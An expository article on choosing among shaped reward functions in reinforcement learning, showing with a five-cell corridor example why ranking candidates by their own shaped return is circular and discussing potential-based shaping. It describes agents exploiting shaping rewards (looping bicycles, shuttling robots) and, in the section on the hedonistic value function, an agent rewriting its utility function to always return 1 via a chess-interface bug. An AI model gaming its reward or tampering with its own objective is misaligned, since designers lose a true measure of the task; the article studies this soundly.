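# Ranking candidate reward functions by their own shaped return

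## Choosing among shaped rewards, and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state it gives a probability to each available action. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects over one run, or episode, averaged over the chance events along the way. Most authors also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Under a reward function $f$, the return of a policy $\pi$ is then

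$$G_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Training adjusts the policy so that this number goes up.

The obvious choice of $f$ is often unusable. For example, if the task is to find a key, unlock a door and reach a square behind it, the obvious reward is 1 for reaching the square and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by acting at random may never get there, so every episode returns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this task in a small grid world called DoorKey-8×8. Agents trained on the bare reward succeeded in an average of 2.3% of their last hundred episodes. Agents reached 97.6% when a language model wrote their reward function and revised it after short trial runs.

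The bare reward in this example is the task reward, which measures what the designer wants without any shaping. A policy's expected score under it is its task return, $J(\pi)$, which papers that borrow their vocabulary from evolution call fitness. A shaped reward is a reward function that the designer uses for training, in place of the task reward or on top of it, because it gives denser guidance. For example, it might reward the agent for picking up the key and again for opening the door. The agent may learn to collect these extra rewards without completing the task. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of an agent that has to find an exit and receives shaping rewards for avoiding obstacles. The agent can avoid obstacles very well without ever reaching the exit.

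*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% thought the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal. So a designer seldom has only one shaped reward, and at some point has to choose among several candidates.

### Two loops

The picking has a standard form, which Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, set out as two nested loops. The inner loop takes one candidate $f$ and runs a learning algorithm on it, which yields a policy $\pi^f$. During this training the agent sees only the shaped reward. The outer loop takes the finished policy, scores it by task return, and uses the score to decide which candidate to keep or to try next. In symbols, the designer wants

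$$f^\star \in \arg\max_{f} \; J(\pi^f).$$

Since the task measure $J$ isn't used in training, it can be far sparser than anything an agent could learn from. It only has to score a complete episode. Dierkes and colleagues use landing time for a simulated lunar lander and the amount of dirt removed for a robot arm wiping a table. This arrangement is attractive because such measures are usually easy to write down. Only $f$ is difficult to design, while $J$ stays simple and close to what the designer cares about.

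The outer loop scores policies, which takes more computation than reading the reward code, because the code can be a poor guide to how well a reward trains. Ma and colleagues compared machine-written rewards with those that human experts had written for the same robots. A few of the machine-written rewards correlated negatively with the human ones and still produced much better policies. A reward's merit also depends on the algorithm that trains on it. Dierkes and colleagues varied reward weights together with settings such as the learning rate and found that the best value of one often depended on the other. $J(\pi^f)$ therefore describes a candidate together with a particular way of training, and it can only be found by training a policy.

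### From evolutionary fitness to ORSO

The two-level formulation comes from a question in cognitive science about what makes a good set of primary rewards. Animals learn from primary rewards such as the taste of food, which evolution fixed because of their effect on reproduction. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function for a given agent, set of possible reward functions and distribution of environments. The agent spends its life in an environment drawn from that distribution, learning from a reward function $r$, and a fitness function $F$ maps the history of that life to a number. The optimal reward function is the $r$ with the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble $F$.

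In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned fixed values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them produced higher fitness than every reward based only on hunger, and all of those included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked when the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and it fell when the difference was larger or smaller. Some rewards valued freedom from thirst so highly that the agent drank far more than the best agent did and ate too little. These agents earned high returns under their own reward functions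 but had low fitness.

Later work kept the definition but changed the search method. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) searches for reward functions with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls the same set-up the "optimal reward problem" and distinguishes the designer's objective reward, which evaluates behaviour, from the reward the designer builds into the agent to guide it.

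Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, uses a large language model to write candidate reward functions. Its formal problem statement closely follows the 2009 definition, except that $F$ scores a policy instead of a lifetime. The designer can access $F$ only by submitting a policy and getting back a number. In each round, the language model (GPT-4) reads the source code of the simulated environment and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, computes each policy's fitness, and selects the reward with the highest fitness. It adds that reward and statistics from its training run to the prompt as the starting point for the next 16. After five rounds, it outputs the reward with the highest fitness seen so far. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times per task, so producing one reward function took up to 400 training runs. The result beat the reward written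 by human experts on 83% of their 29 tasks. More recent systems change the search but select rewards in the same way. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, replaces the evolutionary rounds with a tree search and still evaluates candidates by a task score.

Most of those training runs go to candidates that the search will throw away. ORSO, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, aims to reduce this waste by treating the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts. It starts with $K$ candidates and one untrained policy for each. In each round, a selection rule picks one candidate, and ORSO trains that candidate's policy further, typically for a hundredth of a full training run. It then measures the policy's task return and updates its running statistics. When the budget runs out, it outputs the candidate whose policy has the highest task return, along with that policy. A good selection rule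 tries every candidate early, then concentrates the remaining training on those that look promising.

At the largest budget, ORSO's task return was on average 56% higher than the return from training every candidate equally. The choice of candidate also mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on each of 96 machine-written rewards for a simulated four-legged robot whose task is to run as fast as it can. The best reward gave a mean task return of 10.24, and several gave about 3.

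### When every policy scores zero

All of these procedures use $J(\pi^f)$ to compare candidates, which works only if it differs between them. If every policy has a task return of zero, the $\arg\max$ contains every candidate and the outer loop cannot rank them.

At that point, Eureka sends one of 16 tied rewards forward to the next round, and which one depends on an arbitrary detail of the code. Its prompt instructs the language model to rewrite the entire reward function if success rates stay near zero. That is sensible for a bad candidate, but it amounts to starting again and doesn't help a designer choose among the existing candidates.

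ORSO degrades more gracefully but also ends in a tie. Its best selection rule, D³RB, gives every candidate a coefficient that starts at the same minimum value. Each turn, it trains the candidate with the smallest product of its coefficient and the square root of the number of turns it has had. If, after the turn, that candidate's average task return plus a margin is still below the best average of any candidate minus a margin, the rule doubles that candidate's coefficient, which gives it fewer turns. If every task return is zero, the first quantity is positive and the second is at most zero, so no coefficient ever doubles. Each turn then goes to a candidate that has had the fewest. ORSO therefore spreads its training almost evenly, which is the wasteful strategy it was meant to replace, and returns one of the tied candidates.

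On a hard task with a success-or-nothing score, early readings of zero for every candidate are to be expected. Of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in the Eureka experiments, 19 have a fitness of exactly 1 for success and 0 for anything less. (The exception, a task with two blocks to push, gives half credit when only the left block is in place.) Outer loops also tend to score policies early to save computing time. ORSO takes its first reading after about one hundredth of a normal training run. Dierkes and colleagues use a search method that gives most candidates a ninth of the full training and trains only the promising ones further. Wang and colleagues judge a reward after 500 of the full run's 3,000 episodes.

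The oldest example is the second experiment in the 2009 paper, in which Singh and colleagues put two boxes in the grid and searched 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so fitness was zero under every reward function until then. The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Its agents spent those steps learning to open them and began eating almost at once when food appeared. Comparing fitness at step 10,000 would have shown that reward function tied with all the others.

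A zero, then, can mean either that the candidate is worthless and will stay at zero however long training goes on, or that it needs more time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the set contains at least one near-optimal reward, and they point out that no selection process can succeed if the set contains no good one. Their remedy in that case is to draw new candidates, but a designer who sees only zeros can't tell whether the set contains a good reward.

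Every training run logs the agent's return under the reward it is training on, since the algorithm is trying to increase that return. This is the candidate's own return, $G_f(\pi^f)$, which is the return that $f$ assigns to the policy trained on $f$. Unlike the task returns, the own returns will almost certainly differ, so someone might sort the candidates by own return, producing the own-return ranking, and take the top one.

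None of the procedures described above ranks candidates by their own shaped return. Wang and colleagues come close to doing the opposite. Their system raises an alarm when the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, because the agent may be collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. They call the rule a heuristic and report false alarms. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) replaces the missing task score with an evaluation signal that language models derive from a written description of the task. Still, each candidate's own return is already in the logs, and it may be the only measure that distinguishes the candidates when they all score zero on the task.

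### A corridor with four candidates

An example small enough to check by hand shows what the ranking does. A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0, and at each step it may move one cell left, move one cell right or stay. (Moving left in cell 0 leaves it in cell 0.) The episode ends with a task return of 1 when the robot reaches the goal, cell 4, or with a task return of 0 if it has not arrived after 10 steps. Returns are undiscounted sums of rewards.

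The designer has four candidates:

- PROGRESS gives +1 for each cell the robot moves nearer to the goal and −1 for each cell it moves further away.
- SURVIVAL gives +1 for each step that does not end at the goal.
- CHECKPOINT gives +3 each time the robot enters cell 1.
- DISTANCE gives, after each step, minus the number of cells between the robot and the goal.

None of these is obviously absurd. SURVIVAL resembles the bonus for staying upright that designers routinely give walking robots, and CHECKPOINT rewards a milestone that every route to the goal must pass.

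The designer trains one policy on each candidate and runs out of budget halfway through training. By then, the PROGRESS policy walks to cell 2 and stays there, the SURVIVAL policy stays in cell 0, the CHECKPOINT policy shuttles between cells 0 and 1, and the DISTANCE policy walks to cell 3 and stays there. (These behaviours are assumed for the example. A real learning algorithm would have little difficulty with a corridor this short, and in practice the goal would be much further away.) No policy reaches cell 4, so all four task returns are 0.

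PROGRESS rewards two steps forward and nothing afterwards, so its own return is 2. SURVIVAL gives 1 for each of 10 steps, for a total of 10. The shuttling robot enters cell 1 on steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and receives 3 each time, for a total of 15. The DISTANCE robot is 3 cells from the goal after its first step, 2 after its second, and 1 after each of the remaining eight, for a total of −3 − 2 − 8 = −13.

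Suppose the designer now gets more money and trains all four policies until each collects as much of its own reward as the corridor allows. The PROGRESS policy walks all the way to the goal, for an own return of 4. The DISTANCE policy does the same and collects −3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −6. The SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT policies don't change because they were already optimal, so further training on either reward will not send the robot to cell 4. Walking straight to the goal would earn 3 under SURVIVAL, compared with 10 for standing still, and 3 under CHECKPOINT, compared with 15 for shuttling.

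| Candidate | Own return, half-trained | Task return, half-trained | Own return, fully trained | Task return, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHECKPOINT | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| SURVIVAL | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| PROGRESS | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| DISTANCE | −13 | 0 | −6 | 1 |

After full training, the outer loop works as intended. Task return is higher for PROGRESS and DISTANCE than for the other two rewards. It doesn't distinguish between PROGRESS and DISTANCE, but either is an acceptable choice. Halfway through training, task return doesn't distinguish between any of the four.

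The own-return ranking, by contrast, has no ties and is the same at both points: CHECKPOINT, SURVIVAL, PROGRESS, DISTANCE. The two useless rewards come first, and DISTANCE comes last even though its robot was one step from the end of the corridor. The ranking is circular because each policy is scored by the reward that trained it. Here, that circularity would lead a designer who could continue with only the top two candidates to drop PROGRESS and DISTANCE, the only two that lead to the goal, and use the rest of the budget on a robot that stands still and a robot that paces.

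## Why a reward's own return cannot rank it

The own-return ranking sorts the candidates by the score

$$S(f) = G_f(\pi^f),$$

the return that $f$ assigns to its own policy. In the half-trained corridor, $S$ is 15 for CHECKPOINT, 10 for SURVIVAL, 2 for PROGRESS and −13 for DISTANCE. As measurements these numbers are fine: the CHECKPOINT robot really does collect 15 units of CHECKPOINT reward. The mistake is to take 15 > 2 as a reason to prefer CHECKPOINT to PROGRESS. The score takes no account of the task, and it can also change by any amount while the candidate's guidance to the robot stays exactly the same.

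### The task is missing from the score

The argument that the score ignores the task has five steps:

1. $S(f)$ depends on the reward function $f$, the environment and the training procedure, and on nothing else.
2. Two different tasks can share the environment, the training procedure and the list of candidates.
3. The own-return ranking is then the same for both tasks.
4. Two such tasks can call for opposite rankings.
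5. For at least one of them, therefore, the own-return ranking is wrong.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. The agent is trained only on $f$, and $S$ then measures the finished policy by $f$ again, so the task return $J$ is never used. Many shaped rewards add a shaping term to the task reward, but this doesn't help here because the designer turns to own returns when every policy has scored zero on the task. If the task reward is given only for success, a score of zero means that the task term was zero in every episode, so the own return is the return of the shaping term alone. Letting $J$ influence training, for example by stopping each run when its task return peaks, doesn't help either if the task return stays at zero throughout.

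Step 4 needs only one example, which can be built from any task return $J$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a second task is to avoid whatever the first one rewards, so that its return is $1 - J$. This reverses the order of every pair of candidates that $J$ ranks. The own-return ranking stays the same, so if it orders such a pair correctly for one task, it orders that pair incorrectly for the other. Averaged over the two tasks, it gets exactly half of these pairs right, the same as the expected result of tossing a coin for each pair. Some connection between $S$ and $J$ is still likely because designers write their candidates with a task in mind, but the formula itself doesn't supply one.

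Suppose a second designer wants the robot in the corridor to finish the episode in cell 0, with everything else unchanged. The SURVIVAL robot succeeds because it never leaves cell 0. The CHECKPOINT robot also succeeds because it is back in cell 0 after every even step, including the tenth. The PROGRESS and DISTANCE robots fail. For this designer, the ranking CHECKPOINT, SURVIVAL, PROGRESS, DISTANCE puts both successes above both failures.

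The CHECKPOINT robot succeeds in the ten-step episode by luck. If the episode lasts nine steps instead, the robot finishes in cell 1 and fails. Its own return is still 15, because it enters cell 1 five times in either case. SURVIVAL falls to 9, PROGRESS stays at 2 and DISTANCE rises to −12, so the order doesn't change, even though the robot in first place now fails.

### One function in two roles

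The formula for $S(f)$ is circular because $f$ occurs in it twice. Similarly, a school would learn little about its pupils by comparing their total marks if each pupil had written the marking scheme for their own paper.

The fault is easy to miss because $S$ looks so much like comparisons that are perfectly sound.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $G_f(\pi_1)$ with $G_f(\pi_2)$ | the policy | the reward $f$ |
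| $J(\pi^f)$ with $J(\pi^g)$ | the policy | the task |
| $G_f(\pi^f)$ with $G_g(\pi^g)$ | the policy and the reward | no measure of the policies |

A single reward function can be used to compare two policies by that reward's own measure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses expected return to order all policies, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) derives an ordering from each reward function in the same way. The PROGRESS robot earned 2 when half-trained and 4 when fully trained, so it improved by the PROGRESS measure. These two returns are comparable because both are amounts of PROGRESS reward, although the robot may or may not have improved by the designer's measure.

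The ordinary outer loop also compares policies under one fixed measure, the task return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as the classical arrangement, in which the original objective remains the criterion for evaluation. Own-return ranking instead judges each candidate by a different criterion, its own shaped return. Ranking CHECKPOINT's 15 above PROGRESS's 2 compares entries into cell 1, at 3 points each, with net cells of progress towards the goal.

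### Equal guidance, unequal scores

Suppose the designer multiplies every PROGRESS reward by 8. A step towards the goal now gives a reward of 8, and a step away gives −8. Every policy's return is also multiplied by 8, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and the robot still walks to cell 2 and stops there. But its return rises from 2 to 16, which moves PROGRESS from third place to first, just ahead of CHECKPOINT.

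Multiplying DISTANCE by 8 would lower its own return from −13 to −104, because that return is negative. If the designer instead adds 30 to DISTANCE's reward on the first step of every episode, whatever the robot does, its own return rises to 17, which is higher than even that of the enlarged PROGRESS. Every policy receives the 30, so the differences between policies stay the same and the robot has no reason to behave differently. By adding a suitable first-step constant to each candidate, the designer could produce any of the 24 possible orders of the four without giving any robot a reason to change its behavior.

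Temperature scales, like reward functions, can differ in the size of a unit and in where they put zero. Because 50 degrees Fahrenheit is colder than 20 degrees Celsius, towns can't be ranked by their raw readings when half the thermometers are in Fahrenheit and the rest are in Celsius.

These changes could in principle affect the half-trained robots, since training does not always end at the best policy. In simple cases they provably don't. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimated return for every pair of state and action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If all the estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 8 multiplies every estimate by 8 throughout training, so the highest estimate stays the highest. Systems that store their estimates in a neural network can be sensitive to the size of rewards, so the two runs may produce different policies.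 That would be a reason to compare the two policies by task return, not to credit a robot that stops in cell 2 with 16 points instead of 2.

Skalse and colleagues also give a way to state the problem exactly. One quantity computed from a reward function determines a second if any two reward functions that agree on the first also agree on the second. The complete order in which a reward function ranks all policies does not determine $S$, because PROGRESS and eight times PROGRESS give the same order but different values of $S$. So a designer could know how a candidate compares every possible pair of policies and still be unable to work out its own return. $S$ does not determine the order either. A reward of 10 for reaching cell 4, and nothing otherwise, would tie with SURVIVAL at 10 after full training, even though the robot trained on it walks to the goal and the one trained on SURVIVAL never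 moves.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) requires this kind of invariance in a measure of the distance between two reward functions. It defines two bounded reward functions as equivalent if two changes can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by a positive constant $\lambda$, which covers the multiplication by 8. The second adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a bounded function of the state. This second change is potential-based shaping, and it covers the payment of 30. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, and the distance between them is zero.

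### How potential-based shaping moves the score

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999 to solve a problem with bonuses for progress. Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, using a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm. The learning agent in the simulation received a bonus for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Part of each circle led towards the goal, so the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly.

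Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state is, and to pay the discounted change in potential on each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The term $F$ gives a bonus for moving from a state of low potential to one of high potential, and a penalty of about the same size for moving back. Adding $F$ to any reward function provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Gleave and colleagues restate the converse, that any added term without this form changes the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

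The effect on the own return follows from adding up the payments. Over three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$, they come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Everything in the middle cancels. Over $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, so only the two ends of the episode matter. The end term disappears under either of two conditions. If the process runs forever, with $\gamma$ below 1 and $\Phi$ bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. If episodes end, the designer must set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. In both cases

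$$G_{f+F}(\pi) = G_f(\pi) - \Phi(s_0)$$

for every policy $\pi$. (If the starting state varies, the average of $\Phi$ over the starting states takes the place of $\Phi(s_0)$.) Since the shift is the same for all policies, their order doesn't change. Klassen notes that good policies short of the optimum therefore keep their standing too.

If training produces the same policy, potential-based shaping changes a candidate's own return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the designer can choose $\Phi(s_0)$ freely. For DISTANCE, let $\Phi$ be −30 in cell 0 and zero everywhere else, including at the end of the episode, with no discounting. A robot that leaves cell 0 on the first step and never returns gets a shaping reward of 30 on that step. A robot that stays in cell 0 throughout gets nothing for nine steps and 30 on the tenth, when the episode ends and the potential rises from −30 to zero. A robot that moves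 back and forth between cells 0 and 1 gains 30 on each of its five departures from cell 0 and loses 30 on each of its four returns before the final step, for a total of 30. Every policy gets the same total, though not always on the first step.

If the potential is not zero when the episode ends, shaping can change how policies rank. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the agent's actions affect which state it finishes in, so the leftover term differs from policy to policy. In the corridor, suppose SURVIVAL is given the same potential, but the potential stays at −30 in cell 0 when time runs out. Standing in cell 0 still earns 10, while stepping into cell 1 and staying there now earns 40, although the two were worth the same before. The usual correction, which the paper credits to Grześ (2017), sets the potential to zero on the last step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in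 *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this applies equally to episodes cut off by a time limit, like those in the corridor. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately omits the correction, giving up the guarantee in return for a stronger effect on learning speed.

Ranking by own return works especially badly for candidates that satisfy the condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* observes that if such a candidate's task reward is zero except at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. By the formula above, that return is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If every candidate consists of such a task reward plus potential-based shaping, and no policy reaches the goal, each candidate's own return is minus the potential the designer assigned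 to the starting state, so the designer could have worked out the ranking before training.

For example, suppose one candidate uses the cell number as its potential and another uses minus the distance to the goal, both with zero at the end. Their potentials in cell 0 are 0 and −4, so every robot that fails has an own return of 0 under the first candidate and 4 under the second, whether it stood still or reached cell 3. PROGRESS avoids this only because it doesn't follow the rule that the potential is zero at the end. Its reward on every step is the change in cell number, and it never subtracts the final potential, so its return is the number of the cell where the robot finishes.

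The best potential in theory also scores poorly. Klassen, like Müller and Kudenko, discusses setting $\Phi(s)$ to the optimal value of $s$, which is the highest return that any policy could still obtain from that state. The shaped reward then averages zero for every optimal action and less than zero for every other action, so a learner can recognise a mistake as soon as it makes one. By the shift formula, a perfectly trained policy has an own return of exactly 0, and any worse policy has a negative one. In the corridor, this potential would rank below CHECKPOINT, SURVIVAL and PROGRESS.

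Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can still greatly affect how well a policy trains. Müller and Kudenko gave this ideal potential to a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With initial Q-values of zero, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 removed the instability. The initial values matter because, by a result of Wiewiora's that they cite, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi$ to the initial Q-values and training on the unshaped reward. Every shaped run therefore has an unshaped counterpart that makes the same choices throughout training, but their returns, each measured with the run's own reward, differ by $\Phi(s_0)$.

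### Why a constant on every step is different

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward on every step is harmless when the process runs forever with discounting, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. Gleave and colleagues note that this amounts to potential-based shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 per step would raise a candidate's own return by 100 without changing how the candidate ranks policies.

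When episodes can end early, adding the same constant to every step rewards the agent for prolonging them. If PROGRESS gives an extra 1 per step, walking straight to the goal takes four steps and earns 4 + 4 = 8, while walking to cell 3 and waiting there until time runs out earns 3 + 10 = 13. (A robot that could count its steps could earn 14 by entering the goal on the tenth.) The guarantee from the constant potential in the previous case doesn't hold here, because the potential would have to drop to zero at the end of the episode and the designer has left out the shaping term for that drop. Müller and Kudenko find this omission in an earlier analysis of constant shifts by Sun and colleagues. SURVIVAL is almost entirely a constant per step, so its robot has no reason to approach cell 4.

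The payment of 30 to DISTANCE was harmless because the robot received it whatever it did. A bonus for reaching a milestone, however, depends on behaviour, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can change which course of action earns most, even when the agent can collect it only once. They don't claim policy invariance for their own machine-written rewards, since nothing forces these into the potential-based form. Some changes to a candidate reward therefore affect only its own return, while others that look equally harmless in the code change what the agent learns to do.

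### The hedonistic value function

The problem goes beyond the differences of scale in these examples, as a theorem from a different field shows. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history of actions and observations. At step $t$ the agent chooses an ordinary action $\check a_t$ and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will have from then on, so its full action is the pair $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by the expected discounted sum of its initial utility function, $u_1$, assuming that $u_1$ captures what the designer wants. In that respect $u_1$ corresponds to the task return.

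What the agent does depends on how it values the future, and one of the options they define is the hedonistic value function. Write $h$ for the history before step $t$, $e_t$ for the observation that follows the action, and $h_t$ for the history that includes both. A check mark over a history or an action removes the record of which utility functions the agent adopted. The hedonistic value of taking action $a_t$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is

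$$Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e_t}\big[u_{t+1}(\check h_t) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h_t) \,\big|\, \check h\check a_t\big],$$

with $V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h) = Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h\pi(h))$. The subscript $t+1$ makes the difference. The agent values what happens at step $t$ by the utility function that it adopts at step $t$, and it values each later step by whatever utility function it will have adopted by then.

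Their Theorem 14 concerns the utility function $u'$ that equals 1 for every history. Take any ordinary action $\check a$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that always chooses the pair $(\check a, u')$. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$,

$$V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h) \le V^{\mathrm{he},\pi'}(h).$$

No utility function can exceed 1 on any step, so no policy can have a value above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and $\pi'$ attains that value. The theorem puts no condition on $\check a$, so the agent can do anything in the world, and its performance as measured by $u_1$ can be arbitrarily bad. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move. The agent sets its utility function to return 1, and playing chess well then no longer increases its utility.

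Choosing a reward by its own return has the same structure. The designer picks $f$, as the agent picks $u_{t+1}$, and then uses that choice to evaluate the outcome. Everitt and colleagues propose a "realistic" value function instead, in which the agent uses its current utility function to value the entire future, including what it would do after a modification. An agent that maximises this value has no reason to adopt $u'$, because it would then play worse chess as judged by its current utility function. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a version of this for agents that modify themselves only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications.

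The theorem is only partly parallel to the designer's situation. The reinforcement learning agent in the corridor can't change its reward function. The designer chooses it, once, from a short list that may contain nothing as extreme as $u'$, so the theorem doesn't imply that the worst candidate always ranks first. The theorem also describes an incentive, whereas a designer who sorts by own return gains nothing from a high score and is misreading it. The theorem's remedy, valuing the future by $u_1$, only partly carries over, because it corresponds to scoring policies by task return. The designer tried that first, and every candidate scored zero.

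All the utility functions in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so $u'$ doesn't win by using larger units, and putting all candidates on a common scale per step would not fix the problem. SURVIVAL's reward is already between 0 and 1 per step, and no candidate within those limits can beat its total of 10. A candidate that led the robot straight to the goal could give rewards for only four steps, so its own return could never exceed 4.

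## Which rewards win: large, easy or unrelated to the task

A candidate can reach the top of an own-return ranking because its reward values are large, because the agent can satisfy it easily, or because it rewards behaviour that has little to do with the task. Size limits how much return is available, and ease determines how much of it the agent has collected by the time training stops. Neither determines whether the agent collects it by doing the task or by doing something else.

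CHECKPOINT, which leads the corridor ranking with 15, benefits from being large, easy and unrelated to the task. It gives 3 points at a time where PROGRESS gives 1, the move that earns them is one step from the start, and the shuttling that earns the most never takes the robot past cell 1. SURVIVAL gives only 1 point at a time, but the robot gets it from the first step without learning anything, and gets it for staying away from the goal. PROGRESS has none of these advantages, since it gives at most 4 points in total and the robot has to cross the whole corridor to get them. DISTANCE is at a disadvantage in size because it consists entirely of penalties, and its own return can't rise above −6 however well the robot does.

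### Size

A candidate's own return is a sum of rewards, so it grows with the size and number of those rewards. If CHECKPOINT gave 1 point per entry instead of 3, the same shuttling would earn 5 points and SURVIVAL would rank first.

Whether a designer writes a reward as a bonus or as a penalty matters even more. If the designer changes DISTANCE so that each step gives a reward of 4 minus the distance to the goal, the half-trained robot, which walks to cell 3 and waits there, receives 1 + 2 + 8 × 3 = 27, and the candidate moves from last place to first. Both versions express the same idea and would look natural in code, but the bonus version is worse for the task. Walking into the goal gives the robot only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and ends the episode, so it receives more by waiting in cell 3, and further training won't teach it to enter the goal.

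Longer episodes raise the returns of some candidates but not others. If the time limit rises from 10 steps to 20 and the half-trained robots behave as before, CHECKPOINT's own return doubles to 30 and SURVIVAL's doubles to 20. PROGRESS stays at 2, because the robot has stopped making progress, and DISTANCE falls to −23.

Extra positive terms also raise the return a policy can get without doing the task. A designer might add a term to PROGRESS that gives 1 for each step without a collision. The half-trained robot never collides, so its return rises from 2 to 12 even if it still stops in cell 2. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

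### Loops and survival

In the classic case of an agent earning reward for something other than the task, a bicycle circled to collect progress bonuses. In a passage of *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give the radius of the circles as 20 to 50 metres and acknowledge that their reward function rewarded the circling.

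Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with the goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. A bonus of 3 for moving toward the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still earns −1. The agent therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Without discounting, the loop earns more than that after a little over 200 moves.

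With discounting, the best policy depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 the endless loop is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy rides to the goal. At 0.999 the loop is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106, so the best policy loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found a related problem in agents that learn from a human trainer's rewards. People tend to give positive reward, which leads to "positive circuits" when the discount factor is high.

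One remedy is to cap the bonus. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards an agent for completing simple instructions, such as going to a ball, on the way to a harder one. It gives each bonus at most once per episode, to prevent cycles. The same cap would cut CHECKPOINT's own return from 15 to 3, still more than half-trained PROGRESS's 2. *ELLA* also subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful episode, so that they don't change which policies are best, but it leaves them in place after a failed one. If every policy failed, own returns would consist only of bonuses.

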